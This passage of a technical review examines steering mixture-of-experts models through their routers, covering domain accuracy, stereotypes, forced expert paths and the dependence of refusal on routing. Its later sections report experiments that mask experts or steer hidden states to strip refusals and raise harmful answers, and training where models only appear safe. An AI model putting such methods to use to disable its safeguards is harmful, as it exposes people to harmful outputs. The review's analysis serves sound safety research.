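$$g(e)=P(e\mid D)\,\bigl[P(\text{specific}\mid e)-P(\text{common}\mid e)\bigr],$$

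where P(e | D) is how often the router selects the expert in that subject. An expert that processes 10% of the tokens, 60% of them domain-specific, scores 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02.

Unlike the other scores, this one does not compare the subject with anything else. An expert that handles important words in every subject would score well in all of them, so a high score in mathematics does not establish that an expert is specific to mathematics, whatever happens when the model uses it more.

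Do, Le and Tran tripled the router weight of the best mathematics expert in each of ten models, then tested the models on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. All ten improved, by 3% to 45%. When more experts were promoted, the average score over four subjects rose by 1.5 points in Qwen3-30B-Instruct and by 14.5 points in gpt-oss-120b.

The largest gains may not come from domain experts. Steering raised gpt-oss-120b's chemistry score from 50.2% to 79.2%, but RICE raised it to 78.0% and fine-tuning to 79.8%. The similar results from such different methods suggest that a problem such as unfinished or badly formatted answers was lowering the original model's score. On the biology part of GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-20b improved from 47.4% to 84.2%, but with only 19 questions, that is a change from 9 correct answers to 16.

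The tests of different settings raise more doubts. On biology questions, multiplying the weights of 20 experts by 5 raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, the best result. Multiplying them by 0.1, which should suppress the same experts, also raised accuracy, to 77.0%. Using 5, 10 or 50 experts instead of 20 reduced it to between 73.3% and 74.1%. The main results use the 78.7% score, so Do and colleagues appear to have chosen the setting using the same questions on which they report the gain. They report no control with random experts.

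### Reducing stereotypes

The reweighting experiment by Lee and colleagues provides the strongest negative result. They compared neutral prompts such as "The nurse said that" with versions that add a demographic term, such as "The female nurse said that". All five models they studied routed the two kinds of prompt differently, with median Jensen-Shannon divergence ranging from 0.013 in Mixtral to 0.090 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

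Each expert received a sensitivity score φ between 0 and 1, based mainly on how much its selection rate changed when a prompt mentioned gender, race, religion or nationality. The reweighting multiplied each router probability p by a factor that depends on φ and a strength λ, then rescaled the results:

$$p'(e)\;\propto\;p(e)\,\max\bigl(1-\lambda\,\varphi(e),\,0\bigr).$$

At a strength of 2, the method halves the probability of an expert with φ = 0.25 and sets the probability to zero for any expert with φ of 0.5 or more. It therefore combines soft and hard suppression. In OLMoE, it set the probabilities of seven of the 64 experts in the chosen layer to zero.

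Lee and colleagues measured stereotype preference with the 1,508 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs. They tried steering each layer separately on 300 of the pairs, kept the layers that brought the preference closest to 50% while damaging the model's predictions least, and then chose a steering strength on the same pairs. No strength helped in DeepSeekMoE, so they left that model unchanged. The table gives the results for the other four models in percentage points. The last column covers seven control runs per model, which used random experts, random sensitivity scores or noise added to the router scores.

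| Model | Layers changed | Tokens with a different expert set | Change in stereotype preference (95% interval) | Change in control runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1 of 16 | 99.7% | −0.6 (−1.7 to 0.5) | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3 of 32 | 17.3% | −0.5 (−1.3 to 0.3) | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1 of 24 | 60.7% | −1.3 (−2.2 to −0.3) | −0.4 to 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 48 | 99.4% | −0.8 (−2.1 to 0.5) | −0.7 to 0.8 |

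Only Qwen1.5-MoE has an interval that excludes zero, and its change was larger than in any of these controls. But Lee and colleagues ran 16 such tests, and the result is no longer significant after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.235). Another control, which used random sensitivity scores at the original strength, moved preference by −0.9 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and by −1.5 in Qwen3, the latter a larger change than any targeted one.

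Stronger interventions did no better. At strengths up to 6, preference stayed within 1.3 points of the original, with no consistent trend. It also stayed within that range when Lee and colleagues masked up to 30 experts completely. A control that reversed the sensitivity scores in OLMoE lowered preference by 6.1 points, but it also removed 58 of the 64 experts in the layer and raised perplexity from 29.5 to 53.9. Measures of toxicity, negative terms and stereotyped wording in the models' generated text showed no consistent change.

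Although the average changes were small, the intervention switched Qwen3's preference in about one sentence pair in sixteen. The preference moved from the stereotyped version to the other in 54 pairs and the opposite way in 42, so the intervention did not consistently reduce the preference for stereotypes.

A likely reason is that the experts were responding to the demographic term itself, not to a stereotype about the group. A tester could look for experts linked to stereotypes by comparing routing on matched stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The original comparison also lacks a neutral descriptor, and "the tall nurse" might change routing as much as "the female nurse".

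Lee and colleagues list several other limits:

- The prompts were all in English, and only four of the nine demographic categories they had prepared contributed to the sensitivity scores.
- CrowS-Pairs has known flaws and measures which sentence a model finds more likely, which may not match how the model behaves in use.
- The neutral and demographic prompts differed in length and partly in their templates. On pairs of equal length, OLMoE's change was −1.6 points instead of −0.6.
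- The reweighting was the same for every token, so the study does not cover methods that respond to context.
- Each setting had one run, and the data for choosing settings overlapped with the test data.

The overlap should make the intervention look better than it is, which strengthens the case that its effect is small.

### Choices that can decide the result

**How to change the scores.** Multiplying a weight, multiplying a probability and forcing a selection have different effects. The table shows the effect of each on the toy layer, which normally selects experts A and B with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. Both multiplications use a factor of 4.

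| Method | Promoting A, already selected | Promoting D, ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Force selection, as in SteerMoE | A 0.65, B 0.35 | D 0.50, A 0.50 |
| Multiply the gate weight after selection, as in RICE | A 2.58, B 0.35 | No effect |
| Multiply the probability before selection | A 0.88, B 0.12 | No effect |
| Multiply the raw score before selection | A above 0.99, B below 0.01 | D's score falls from −0.5 to −2.0 |

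Forcing the selection of an expert changes almost nothing if that expert already ranks highest, but it can give an unsuitable expert half the weight. Multiplying an expert's raw score, or logit, has the opposite of the intended effect when the score is negative. Do, Le and Tran say their method multiplies the "weight (or logit)", so anyone reproducing it needs to check which one the code uses.

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce stereotypes by masking at most 30 experts, or 0.5% of those in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fayyaz and colleagues suppressed 500 in the same model to improve faithfulness. Because the two studies targeted different behaviours, masking 500 experts might not have reduced stereotypes, but the smaller test does not rule out that it would. Testing both promotion and suppression at several strengths is more informative than testing one setting. If promoting and suppressing the same experts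 both raise a score, the experts' supposed role does not explain the gain.

Lee and colleagues chose which layers to change using three different samples of 300 sentence pairs, and the resulting sets ranged from one to ten layers. Only Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE had any layers that appeared in all three sets. Changing a single layer affected at most 11 of the 300 pairs, so small differences between samples could determine which layers came out best. Language steering also worked only in a certain range of layers. Repeating the choice on new samples and reporting how often each layer reappears would show how stable the choice is.

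A random control set should match the chosen experts in number, layer and frequency of use. In *Routes of Reasoning*, the ten experts most associated with planning, reflection or conclusion received 15% to 23% of the layer's routing weight, whereas ten average experts would receive 7.8%. Suppressing ten random experts would therefore usually disturb the model less. This difference cannot explain why random sets lengthened answers while the chosen ones shortened them, but it could matter in a test where both change the result in the same direction. Lee and colleagues also adjusted their noise until it raised perplexity about as much as the targeted change did. Several random sets are necessary because any one may be unusually harmful or harmless.

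A tester needs one dataset for scoring the experts, a second (the development set) for choosing the layers, strength and number of experts, and a third for the final result. Of the studies here, *Routes of Reasoning* comes closest. The development set also has to be large enough to distinguish between settings. With 300 sentence pairs, the standard error of a preference rate is as high as 2.9 percentage points, more than twice the largest change that Lee and colleagues found with their chosen settings. Comparing settings on the same pairs reduces the error, but their results at strengths from 0 to 3 still differed by at most nine pairs.

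## Forcing tokens onto a chosen expert path

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, three uses of the colon followed visibly different expert paths, but the comparison could not show whether a path affects what the model generates next. Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested this in *What MoE Routing Controls* by forcing tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto paths the router would not have chosen.

### Building a path and applying it

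To build a path for a topic such as religion, Athmaram and colleagues chose tokens that clearly express it, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith". They ran each token through the model and recorded its top-scoring expert in every layer. Each layer's target is the expert that ranked first for the most tokens.

They then added a fixed bias to the target expert's router score in each steered layer. The router still chose the other seven experts. Most experiments used a bias of 8 and steered layers 16 to 31 of the model's 48. Unlike SteerMoE, the method promotes exactly one expert in every steered layer and suppresses none.

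Gate weights depend on exponentials of the scores, so adding 8 to the target expert's score multiplies its weight relative to any other expert's by e⁸, or about 2,981. In the toy layer with scores of 2.00, 1.40, 1.38 and −0.50, a bias of 8 on D raises its score to 7.50. The router then selects D and A, and D gets a gate weight of 0.996, compared with about half under SteerMoE's rule.

The main control is a random path, which applies the same bias to one randomly drawn expert per layer. It shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the routing at all.

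### A format path changes the text

Athmaram and colleagues promoted the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39 while the model continued Python code after the colon in a type annotation, as in "total: float".

| Path promoted | Digits as a share of generated characters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| Clock time | 0.79 |
| Random | 0.02 |

The clock-time path produced nine times as many digits as the unsteered model and 44 times as many as the random path. The second ratio is higher because the random path suppressed digits. In all six combinations of the three kinds of colon, steering raised the probability of the target use's typical tokens to between 2 and 40 times the random path's level.

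The printed outputs are strings such as "040610000061", not recognisable times. The path may therefore only make the model produce digits, which follow every colon in a clock time. Forcing a path built from another token that precedes digits, such as a dollar sign, would help test this. If that path produced the same strings, the result would have little to do with clock times.

Steering the middle layers had the largest effect. With a bias of 16, it gave tokens typical of clock times a probability of 0.418, compared with 0.076 for steering the early layers and 0.088 for the late ones.

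### A topic path changes the probabilities

A path built from religious words might make religious words more likely simply by making the model repeat them. To avoid this, Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese tokens and measured its effect on English words, which share no tokens with the Chinese ones. They steered 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about".

Forcing tokens onto the chosen path raised the probability of English religion words to 7.1 times its level under the random path, and to 12.4 times for a second list of religion words. The increase appeared in 54 of the 60 prompts for the first list and 57 for the second. It was larger than the effect of any of 30 different random paths. A money path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, but had no effect on a second list of money words.

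The total probability of religion words rose from 0.12% to 0.83%. The 0.12% figure seems to come from the random path. In a later test, the unsteered model gave these words a probability of 0.29%. If that figure also applies here, the religion path raised their probability to only about three times its normal level.

#### A harder control than random paths

Paths for other topics are a better test of whether the effect is specific to religion. Athmaram and colleagues promoted each of nine topics' paths and measured the words for all nine topics. They report shifts in log-odds, which convert to approximate probability ratios because the probabilities are so low. The religion path made religion words about 13 times as likely as the random path did. The nature path made them about five times as likely, but made nature words a third less likely.

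The religion path was only about 2.5 times as effective at producing religion words as a path built for nature. The law path raised religion words about as much as it raised law words. Some of the religion path's apparent effect may come from religion words being easy to raise.

Religion and money were also the exceptions among the nine topics. Law steered weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not steer reliably. Neither the frequency of a topic's words nor the distinctiveness of their vectors predicted which topics would work. Both correlations were 0.11, but with nine topics only a correlation above about 0.67 would have been statistically significant.

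### Why digits reach the text and topics do not

The money path raised the probability of money words, but they stayed at about 1% of the generated words, no higher than with the random path. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits, unlike topic words, reinforce themselves, because each digit the model writes makes another more likely.

To test the first half of this explanation, they promoted the clock-time path for only some of the 12 generated tokens. The third column below is a rough calculation of what would happen without reinforcement. It assumes that every steered token is a digit, that the others contain digits at the normal rate, and that all tokens are equally long.

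| Tokens steered | Share of digits observed | Share expected without reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| First four | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| All twelve | 0.79 | 1.00 |

After four steered tokens, the model kept writing far more digits than usual. Steering only the first token gives much weaker evidence, because a single digit accounts for most of the increase. When steering began after the fourth token, the share was 0.41, so the path could also start a run of digits later in the text.

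Steering may also contribute to the continued digits, along with the written text, because it changes the attention states that the model stores for the first four tokens, and later tokens draw on those states. Placing the same four digits in the prompt without steering would test whether the text is enough to explain the continued digits. It would be if the model then continued with just as many.

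Athmaram and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for topics, and there is a simpler explanation for the difference. The clock-time path gave its typical tokens a probability of 0.457 at a bias of 8, while the religion path gave all the listed religion words a combined probability of 0.0083. A model that samples from those probabilities would write about one religion word in every 120 tokens, and a model that always picks the most probable token might never write one. Once a topic word appears, it may still lead to more topic words, since a text that mentions a church often goes on to mention a priest. A tester could check this by inserting one religion word and counting how many follow without steering.

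### Which expert, and how much weight

The bias brings the target expert into the selected set and also gives it an unusually large gate weight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert that naturally ranks first has a gate weight of about 0.42. Under the bias, the target's weight was about 0.96, leaving about 0.04 for the other seven selected experts combined.

A weight of 0.96 is 24 times the combined weight of the other seven. Since the bias multiplied the target expert's share by 2,981, its original share was typically less than 1% of their combined share. The router probably ranked it well below the experts it would normally select.

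Gate weight affects the result even when the top expert stays the same. With a bias of 6, the clock-time path's target expert already ranked first in every steered layer. Raising the bias to 8 kept it there but increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

The effect of forcing an expert depends on which expert is chosen, not only on its weight. Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion expert or a random one into the selected set at several weights. As the weight increased, the probability of religion words rose from 0.25% to 1.4% with the religion expert but stayed at or below the unsteered level of 0.29% with the random one. Experts that matched the religion expert in frequency of use or output size did not reproduce the effect either. With full steering, the religion path made religion words 3.7 times as probable as the frequency-matched experts did and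 6.6 times as probable as the size-matched experts did.

It is less clear that the religion expert has this effect at a natural weight. The researchers set its weight before the model rescaled all eight weights to add up to one, so the expert's final weight was higher than the one they had set.

| Weight set | Weight received | Religion words, relative to unsteered model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
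| 0.42 | 0.55 | 3.45 times | 1.44 to 9.82 |
| 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.95 times | 0.49 to 1.81 |

The setting meant to imitate a natural top expert thus gave the expert about a third more weight than a natural top expert receives. On the second word list, the increase at that setting was 2.91 times, with an interval from 0.76 to 5.52, so it was not statistically significant. The lower setting was meant to give the expert an equal share of one eighth, but it gave more than twice that and still had no measurable effect.

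The experiment did not test a weight of 0.42, which lies between the two that the expert received. Both rows imply that the other seven weights added up to about 0.34 before rescaling. To deliver 0.42, a tester would have to set the expert's weight to about 0.25 before rescaling, because 0.25/(0.25 + 0.34) is about 0.42.

Even at a natural weight, the forced path would be unusually consistent. On average, 47% of religious tokens used a layer's most common top expert. A typical religious token would therefore match the target path in about seven or eight of the 16 steered layers, whereas a forced token matches it in all 16.

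These results do not conflict with Chen and Yao's finding that replacing the chosen experts damages predictions far more than equalising their weights. Equalising gives each of the eight experts a weight of one eighth, whereas the bias leaves seven of them with almost no weight.

### Results in other models

Athmaram and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on three other models. They expected steering to work better where each topic has its own path, and checked this for six topics.

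| Model | Topics with their own path | Religion words, relative to random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

The paper concludes that steering works better when topics have more distinct paths, but the table hardly supports this. Steering has little effect on OLMoE, where every topic has its own path, and more effect on Qwen1.5-MoE, where only half of the topics do. The paper reports no effect for DeepSeek, although a ratio of 0.2 would mean that the religion path produced far fewer religion words than the random one.

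#### Keeping the total weight fixed

Another possible cause of OLMoE's weak response is that it does not rescale its gate weights. The bias therefore raised their total from about 0.4 to about 0.98, which more than doubled the strength of the routed experts' contribution to the residual stream in every steered layer. Qwen3 always rescales its gate weights, so their total stays at one.

With the original bias, OLMoE's share of digits on the clock-time path was 0.04. When the researchers scaled the steered weights back to their usual total, the share rose to 0.28, compared with 0.00 for a random path. Only four of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and the text was still very unnatural. The unsteered model's average loss on this text was 5.9 per token, compared with 8.6 without the rescaling and 0.8 on text the unsteered model generated itself.

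Even with the correction, the religion path did not make religion words more likely than they were without steering. Their probability was 0.30% on the religion path, 0.23% on a random path and 0.32% without steering. Comparing the religion path only with the random path would make steering seem to work, so results should also include the unsteered model.

The length of the output can vary even when the expert weights add up to a fixed total. If experts return perpendicular vectors of equal length, an output with one weight of 0.42 and seven equal smaller ones is about half as long as an output with one weight of 0.96. Real experts won't match this assumption exactly, but steering could roughly double the length of the routed output even in Qwen3. A tester should measure that length directly.

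### Why a path that works may not be one the model needs

The forcing experiments test whether a path is sufficient to produce an effect, not whether it is necessary, meaning that the model relies on it in normal use. Suppose that either of two experts can make "church" a likely next word. Forcing the model to use one of them will raise the probability of "church", but removing that expert may change nothing, because the other can still produce the effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against inferring necessity from sufficiency in interpretability research generally.

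Athmaram and colleagues ran a first test of whether the target experts were necessary, using 64 fill-in prompts per concept. They removed one target expert in one layer where the router had selected it naturally, and compared the effect with that of removing a similar expert outside the path. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than the control did, with an interval from 0.62 points lower to 0.04 points higher. In the clock-time prompts, the original probability was 99.98%, so removing even an important expert might have barely lowered it.

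This null result is only weak evidence that the path is unimportant, because removing one expert rarely does much. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight selected experts in one layer at a time. In the layers they tested from the first to the tenth, removing seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083, equivalent to lowering the correct token's probability by at most about 8% of its value. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 and removing seven raised it by 0.431. They also found that no general routing statistic, such as how often a model uses an expert, reliably predicted which removals would do more harm.

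#### Removing several experts together

Removing several experts together can reveal that a model depends on them, even when removing them one at a time does not. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked a model factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more in the languages where it answered correctly. They then switched those experts off and asked the question again.

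Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn switched off an average of about 17 experts identified for each question in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model lost 35.5% of its previously correct answers. It lost 4.4% when they switched off random sets of the same size, and 7.4% with sets identified for a different question. Promoting the identified experts did not help in brief trials. They suggest that the experts need information from earlier layers that promotion cannot supply. These results suggest that the experts are necessary for many answers but not sufficient, the reverse of what the forcing experiments suggest about the religion path.

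The method works only for questions that the model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, so it selects fragile knowledge. The researchers also tried it with 11 English wordings of each question instead of translations. This meant logging expert selection across reworded prompts, but they report the effect of switching experts off (18.2% of correct answers lost in Qwen3), not how much the selection changed.

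Removal can do far more damage when the set is larger. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the individual neurons inside experts by their importance for a subject. Zeroing the top 10% for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models. A pruning method that removed the same number of neurons lowered scores by less than five points. But pruning normally aims to remove the least useful parts, so removing random neurons would be a fairer control.

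Ternovtsii and Bilak found that forcing and blocking experts gave consistent results for words about time in their small model. Steering the model towards an expert for these words raised their probability by a median of 321%. Blocking one such expert lowered it by 33.7%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Steering also worked for number words, but blocking an expert for them changed nothing because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. Each expert in this model can write in only one direction of the residual stream, so a single expert may matter more than it would in a large model.

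#### A test at natural values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose measuring both properties without pushing a model outside its normal range. They study features in dense models, but the design also suits expert paths. Let c₀ be a neutral prompt and c₁ a matched religious one, with Z₀ and Z₁ the experts and gate weights that the model naturally uses on each. If Y is the average probability of religion words, the two measures are

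$$\text{installation}=\frac{Y(c_0,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)}{Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)},\qquad \text{removal}=\frac{Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_1,Z_0)}{Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)}.$$

Suppose religion words have a probability of 4.0% after the religious prompts and 0.3% after the neutral ones, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. If copying the religious routing into the neutral prompts raises the probability from 0.3% to 1.0%, installation is 0.7/3.7, or 0.19. If copying the neutral routing into the religious prompts lowers it from 4.0% to 3.8%, removal is 0.2/3.7, or 0.05. The routing would then account for little of the difference, even if a bias of 8 could steer the model strongly.

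The two measures can differ greatly. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing a direction linked to unfamiliar names reproduced 89% of the model's extra tendency to say that it did not know the answer, but removing the direction eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures for a similar direction were 27% and 61%. Che and Li also took a feature known to steer Gemma strongly and set it to a high but natural value. The rate of "don't know" answers rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant. It rose by 12 points when the feature was set to a value that the model never reached on its own.

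To test the religion path, a tester could block its target experts in all 16 layers while the model reads and continues religious text. One control would block a path matched for frequency and output size, and another would block the path for a different topic, such as nature. Keeping the total routed weight at its usual level would avoid the problem seen in OLMoE. If blocking had no effect, backup routes could be the reason, since a second-ranked expert in each layer might do the same work.

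## Judging how far safety behaviour depends on routing

Researchers disagree about how much a mixture-of-experts chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends on the router. *SAFEX* (2025) argues that refusal relies on a small number of particular experts, so a model that stops using them will often comply with such requests. *RARE* argues instead that the router chooses experts mainly for the topic, and that refusal depends on what those experts compute from the hidden state.

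| Test | Prediction if refusal relies on a few experts | Prediction if experts chosen for the topic compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare routing on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic | Clear differences | Small differences |
| Mask the experts linked to refusal | Refusals fall and other abilities survive | Refusals and other abilities fall together |
| Change the hidden state but keep the same experts | Most refusals remain | Refusals can disappear |

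On the first test, the probes of refusal and intent described earlier support the second view, although differences in vocabulary make the results hard to interpret.

### Masking a few experts

The main evidence for the first view comes from masking experiments on four models. The last column of the table shows how often the unmasked models refused jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals.

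| Model | Experts masked | Share of routed experts | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals of jailbreaks, nothing masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 5 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The summary of *SAFEX* gives the fall in Qwen3's refusal rate as 22%, which means 22 percentage points. Relative to the original rate, the fall was 23.5%. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse more than quadrupled, from 6.4% to 28.4%.

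Masking these 12 experts had a large effect, given that they are only 0.2% of the total. But the model still refused about three-quarters as many requests as before, so most of its refusals did not depend on them. The choice of experts clearly mattered, because masking 15 that the researchers had selected less carefully lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points. The researchers report no control with random experts matched for frequency of use.

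The researchers also identified experts they believe detect harmful content. Probes trained on these experts' outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than probes trained on randomly chosen nearby experts, but that information may not affect whether the model refuses.

A refusal rate does not show whether the answers a model did give were harmful or garbled. In *RARE*, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a classifier to count harmful answers and also tested general knowledge. They compared their method with SAFEX's masking and with SteerMoE, which promotes and suppresses experts. The figures are averages over six models.

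| Intervention | Harmful answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 77.8% |
| Masking, as in SAFEX | 32.0% | 50.1% |
| SteerMoE | 46.3% | 64.5% |
| RARE, which protects routing | 53.3% | 67.8% |

Masking increased harmful answers, so the models were not just producing nonsense. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by 27.7 points. Guessing would score 25% on this four-option test, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Masking experts that handled only refusal would not have lowered accuracy like this. The masks may differ from those in the original experiments, so the loss from masking the 12 experts in Qwen3 may not be exactly the same.

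The last row supports the second view, because it shows that a model can stop refusing while its routing stays almost the same. It is weaker evidence that changing hidden states works better than changing experts, because Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of building the steering vector, and the other four produced harmful answers less often than SteerMoE (19.6% to 38.0% of the time).

### A mixed result in Mixtral

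*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared expert use on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral used 22 of its 256 experts more often on the harmless prompts, 18 more often on the harmful ones, and the other 216 about equally on both. Siddiky counted an expert's use as different if its share of the layer's selections changed by at least five percentage points, a threshold chosen by inspecting the data. With so few prompts, some of these differences are probably chance. Comparing two halves of the harmless set would show how many to expect by chance.

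Siddiky then suppressed five experts and gave the model 100 harmful prompts. The number of restricted responses, meaning refusals and other answers that gave no real help, fell from 24 to 14. Eighteen responses became unrestricted and eight became restricted. If suppression had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (exact sign test, p = 0.08).

A second set of five experts, chosen by a different measure, gave a clearer result. Restricted responses fell from 34 to 22, as 15 responses stopped being restricted and three became restricted (p = 0.008). Neither test included random experts as a control. The two tests were separate runs, and their counts of restricted responses before the intervention differed by ten, as much as the first intervention changed.

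The baseline rates also differ between papers. *SAFEX* reports that unmodified Mixtral refused 70.8% of harmful requests, compared with restricted-response rates of 24% or 34% here. The prompts and definitions of refusal differ, so a 20-point fall in one paper can't be compared directly with a 10-point fall in the other.

Marbut and colleagues broke refusal steering down by expert in three models. They found that a steering vector built from a single expert's output achieved 78% of the full effect on average. In two of the models, though, experts chosen using routing statistics worked no better than random ones.

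### Why both views can be partly right

The five experts in Siddiky's first test were ones that Mixtral used more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. If suppressing them does reduce refusals, then refusals can depend on experts that the router selects for reasons other than a prompt's harmfulness.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first representing chemistry and the second harmful intent. If an expert's router row is (1, 0), a harmless chemistry question (1, 0) and a harmful one (1, 1) both give it a score of 1, so the routing is identical. The expert could still multiply the second number by a vector that makes refusal more likely, which would affect only the harmful question, while its other outputs helped with both. Masking the expert would reduce refusals and make the model worse at chemistry.

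This account fits the masking results, the loss of general knowledge and the similar routing for harmful and harmless prompts. It conflicts only with a stronger version of the first view, in which the experts specialise in safety and the router selects them because a request is harmful.

The installation measure from Che and Li could test that stronger version. If routing triggers refusal, forcing a model to process a harmless request with the experts it used for a matched refused request should make it refuse the harmless one. Forcing it to use the experts from a different harmless request would provide a control.

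### Safety training that changes routes instead of experts

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that safety training can make a mixture-of-experts model look safer than it is. When developers fine-tune all of a model's weights to refuse jailbreaks, the training loss falls if the experts behind the harmful answers learn to refuse, but also if the router starts sending jailbreaks to other experts that already tend to refuse. In the second case, which they call an alignment shortcut, the original experts keep their old behaviour, and a different prompt may still reach them.

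Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading jailbreak prompts. They then made the fine-tuned model use the same experts while it read those prompts, and let it generate its answers normally. If training had repaired the experts, the answers should have stayed harmless. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses for three jailbreak methods. RASA is their proposed remedy.

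| Jailbreak method | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Second | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Third | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

With the original routes restored, the fully fine-tuned model kept 27% to 49% of its improvement, while the model trained with RASA kept 89% to 96%. Full fine-tuning had therefore partly repaired the experts, but much of the model's apparent safety depended on the new routes. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop of about 40 points in Mixtral.

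Full fine-tuning had moved the routing five to nine times as far from the original as RASA had, so restoring the original routes disturbed the fully fine-tuned model more, which weakens the comparison. A control would force both models onto routes that differ from their own by the same amount but do not come from the original model.

Full fine-tuning also damaged the models badly. After training on one jailbreak method, OLMoE solved about 1% of GSM8K mathematics problems, down from 62%, and refused virtually all of XSTest's harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones. Developers normally mix harmless requests into safety training to prevent this, so the shortcut may be weaker in ordinary practice.

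#### The remedy and its results

RASA alternates between two steps. First, it freezes the router and trains only the experts most closely associated with successful jailbreaks, about 10% to 15% of each layer. The router can't avoid these experts during this step, so they have to learn to refuse. Next, it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbreak like the plain version of the same request, which the model already refuses. If p̄ is the average router distribution in a layer over a batch of prompts, the second step minimises

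$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}}\,\Vert\,\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}}\right),$$

where L is the number of layers.

After training on all three jailbreak methods, OLMoE gave harmless responses 98% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which originally scored between 4% and 9%, reached 100% on all three. OLMoE's figures were slightly lower, at 93% to 96%, when a second language model judged the responses. Scores on general tests stayed roughly the same or improved, but the models refused more harmless requests. Refusals on XSTest rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3.

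The training carried over well to new harmful requests, where OLMoE responded harmlessly 87% to 99% of the time, but less well to new jailbreak methods. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on only the third method, it responded harmlessly to the other two just 0% and 6% of the time. A version of RASA designed for attackers who adapt over several turns of conversation still failed against them about half the time.

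#### Which experts learned to refuse

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the repaired experts were responsible for OLMoE's improvement. Restoring those experts' original weights reduced the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, whereas restoring the same number of random experts reduced it only to 92%. This control is weaker than it looks because RASA had trained only about a quarter of OLMoE's experts, so restoring most of the random ones changed nothing.

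Copying the repaired experts into the original model without changing the router is more informative. This raised the share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%, about 70% of the full gain.

Another experiment suggests that many different sets of experts can learn to produce refusals, not just those particular ones. Liang and colleagues trained an equal number of randomly chosen experts instead, and the models resisted the jailbreak used in training just as well, but they also refused 22 to 72 percentage points more of the harmless requests. The choice of experts apparently mainly affects how much the training disturbs other behaviour.

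### Routing as a warning signal

Even if routing does not cause refusals, it might help a provider detect harmful requests. *RouteScan* (2026) infers expert use from GPU activity while a model reads a prompt. It reports an AUROC above 0.91 on several open models, including for jailbreak formats the detector had not seen. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

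That is a strong result, but the detector could still raise many false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can catch 83% of harmful requests while flagging 17% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, only about one flag in 200 would be correct. The signal would be more useful for deciding which requests to check further than for blocking them.

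A high AUROC also fits both views of refusal. Harmful requests tend to concern certain subjects, so a detector could score well by detecting only the subject. Testing it on harmless questions about the same subjects, such as how to store dangerous chemicals safely, would show whether it detects anything beyond the subject.

#### Router confidence

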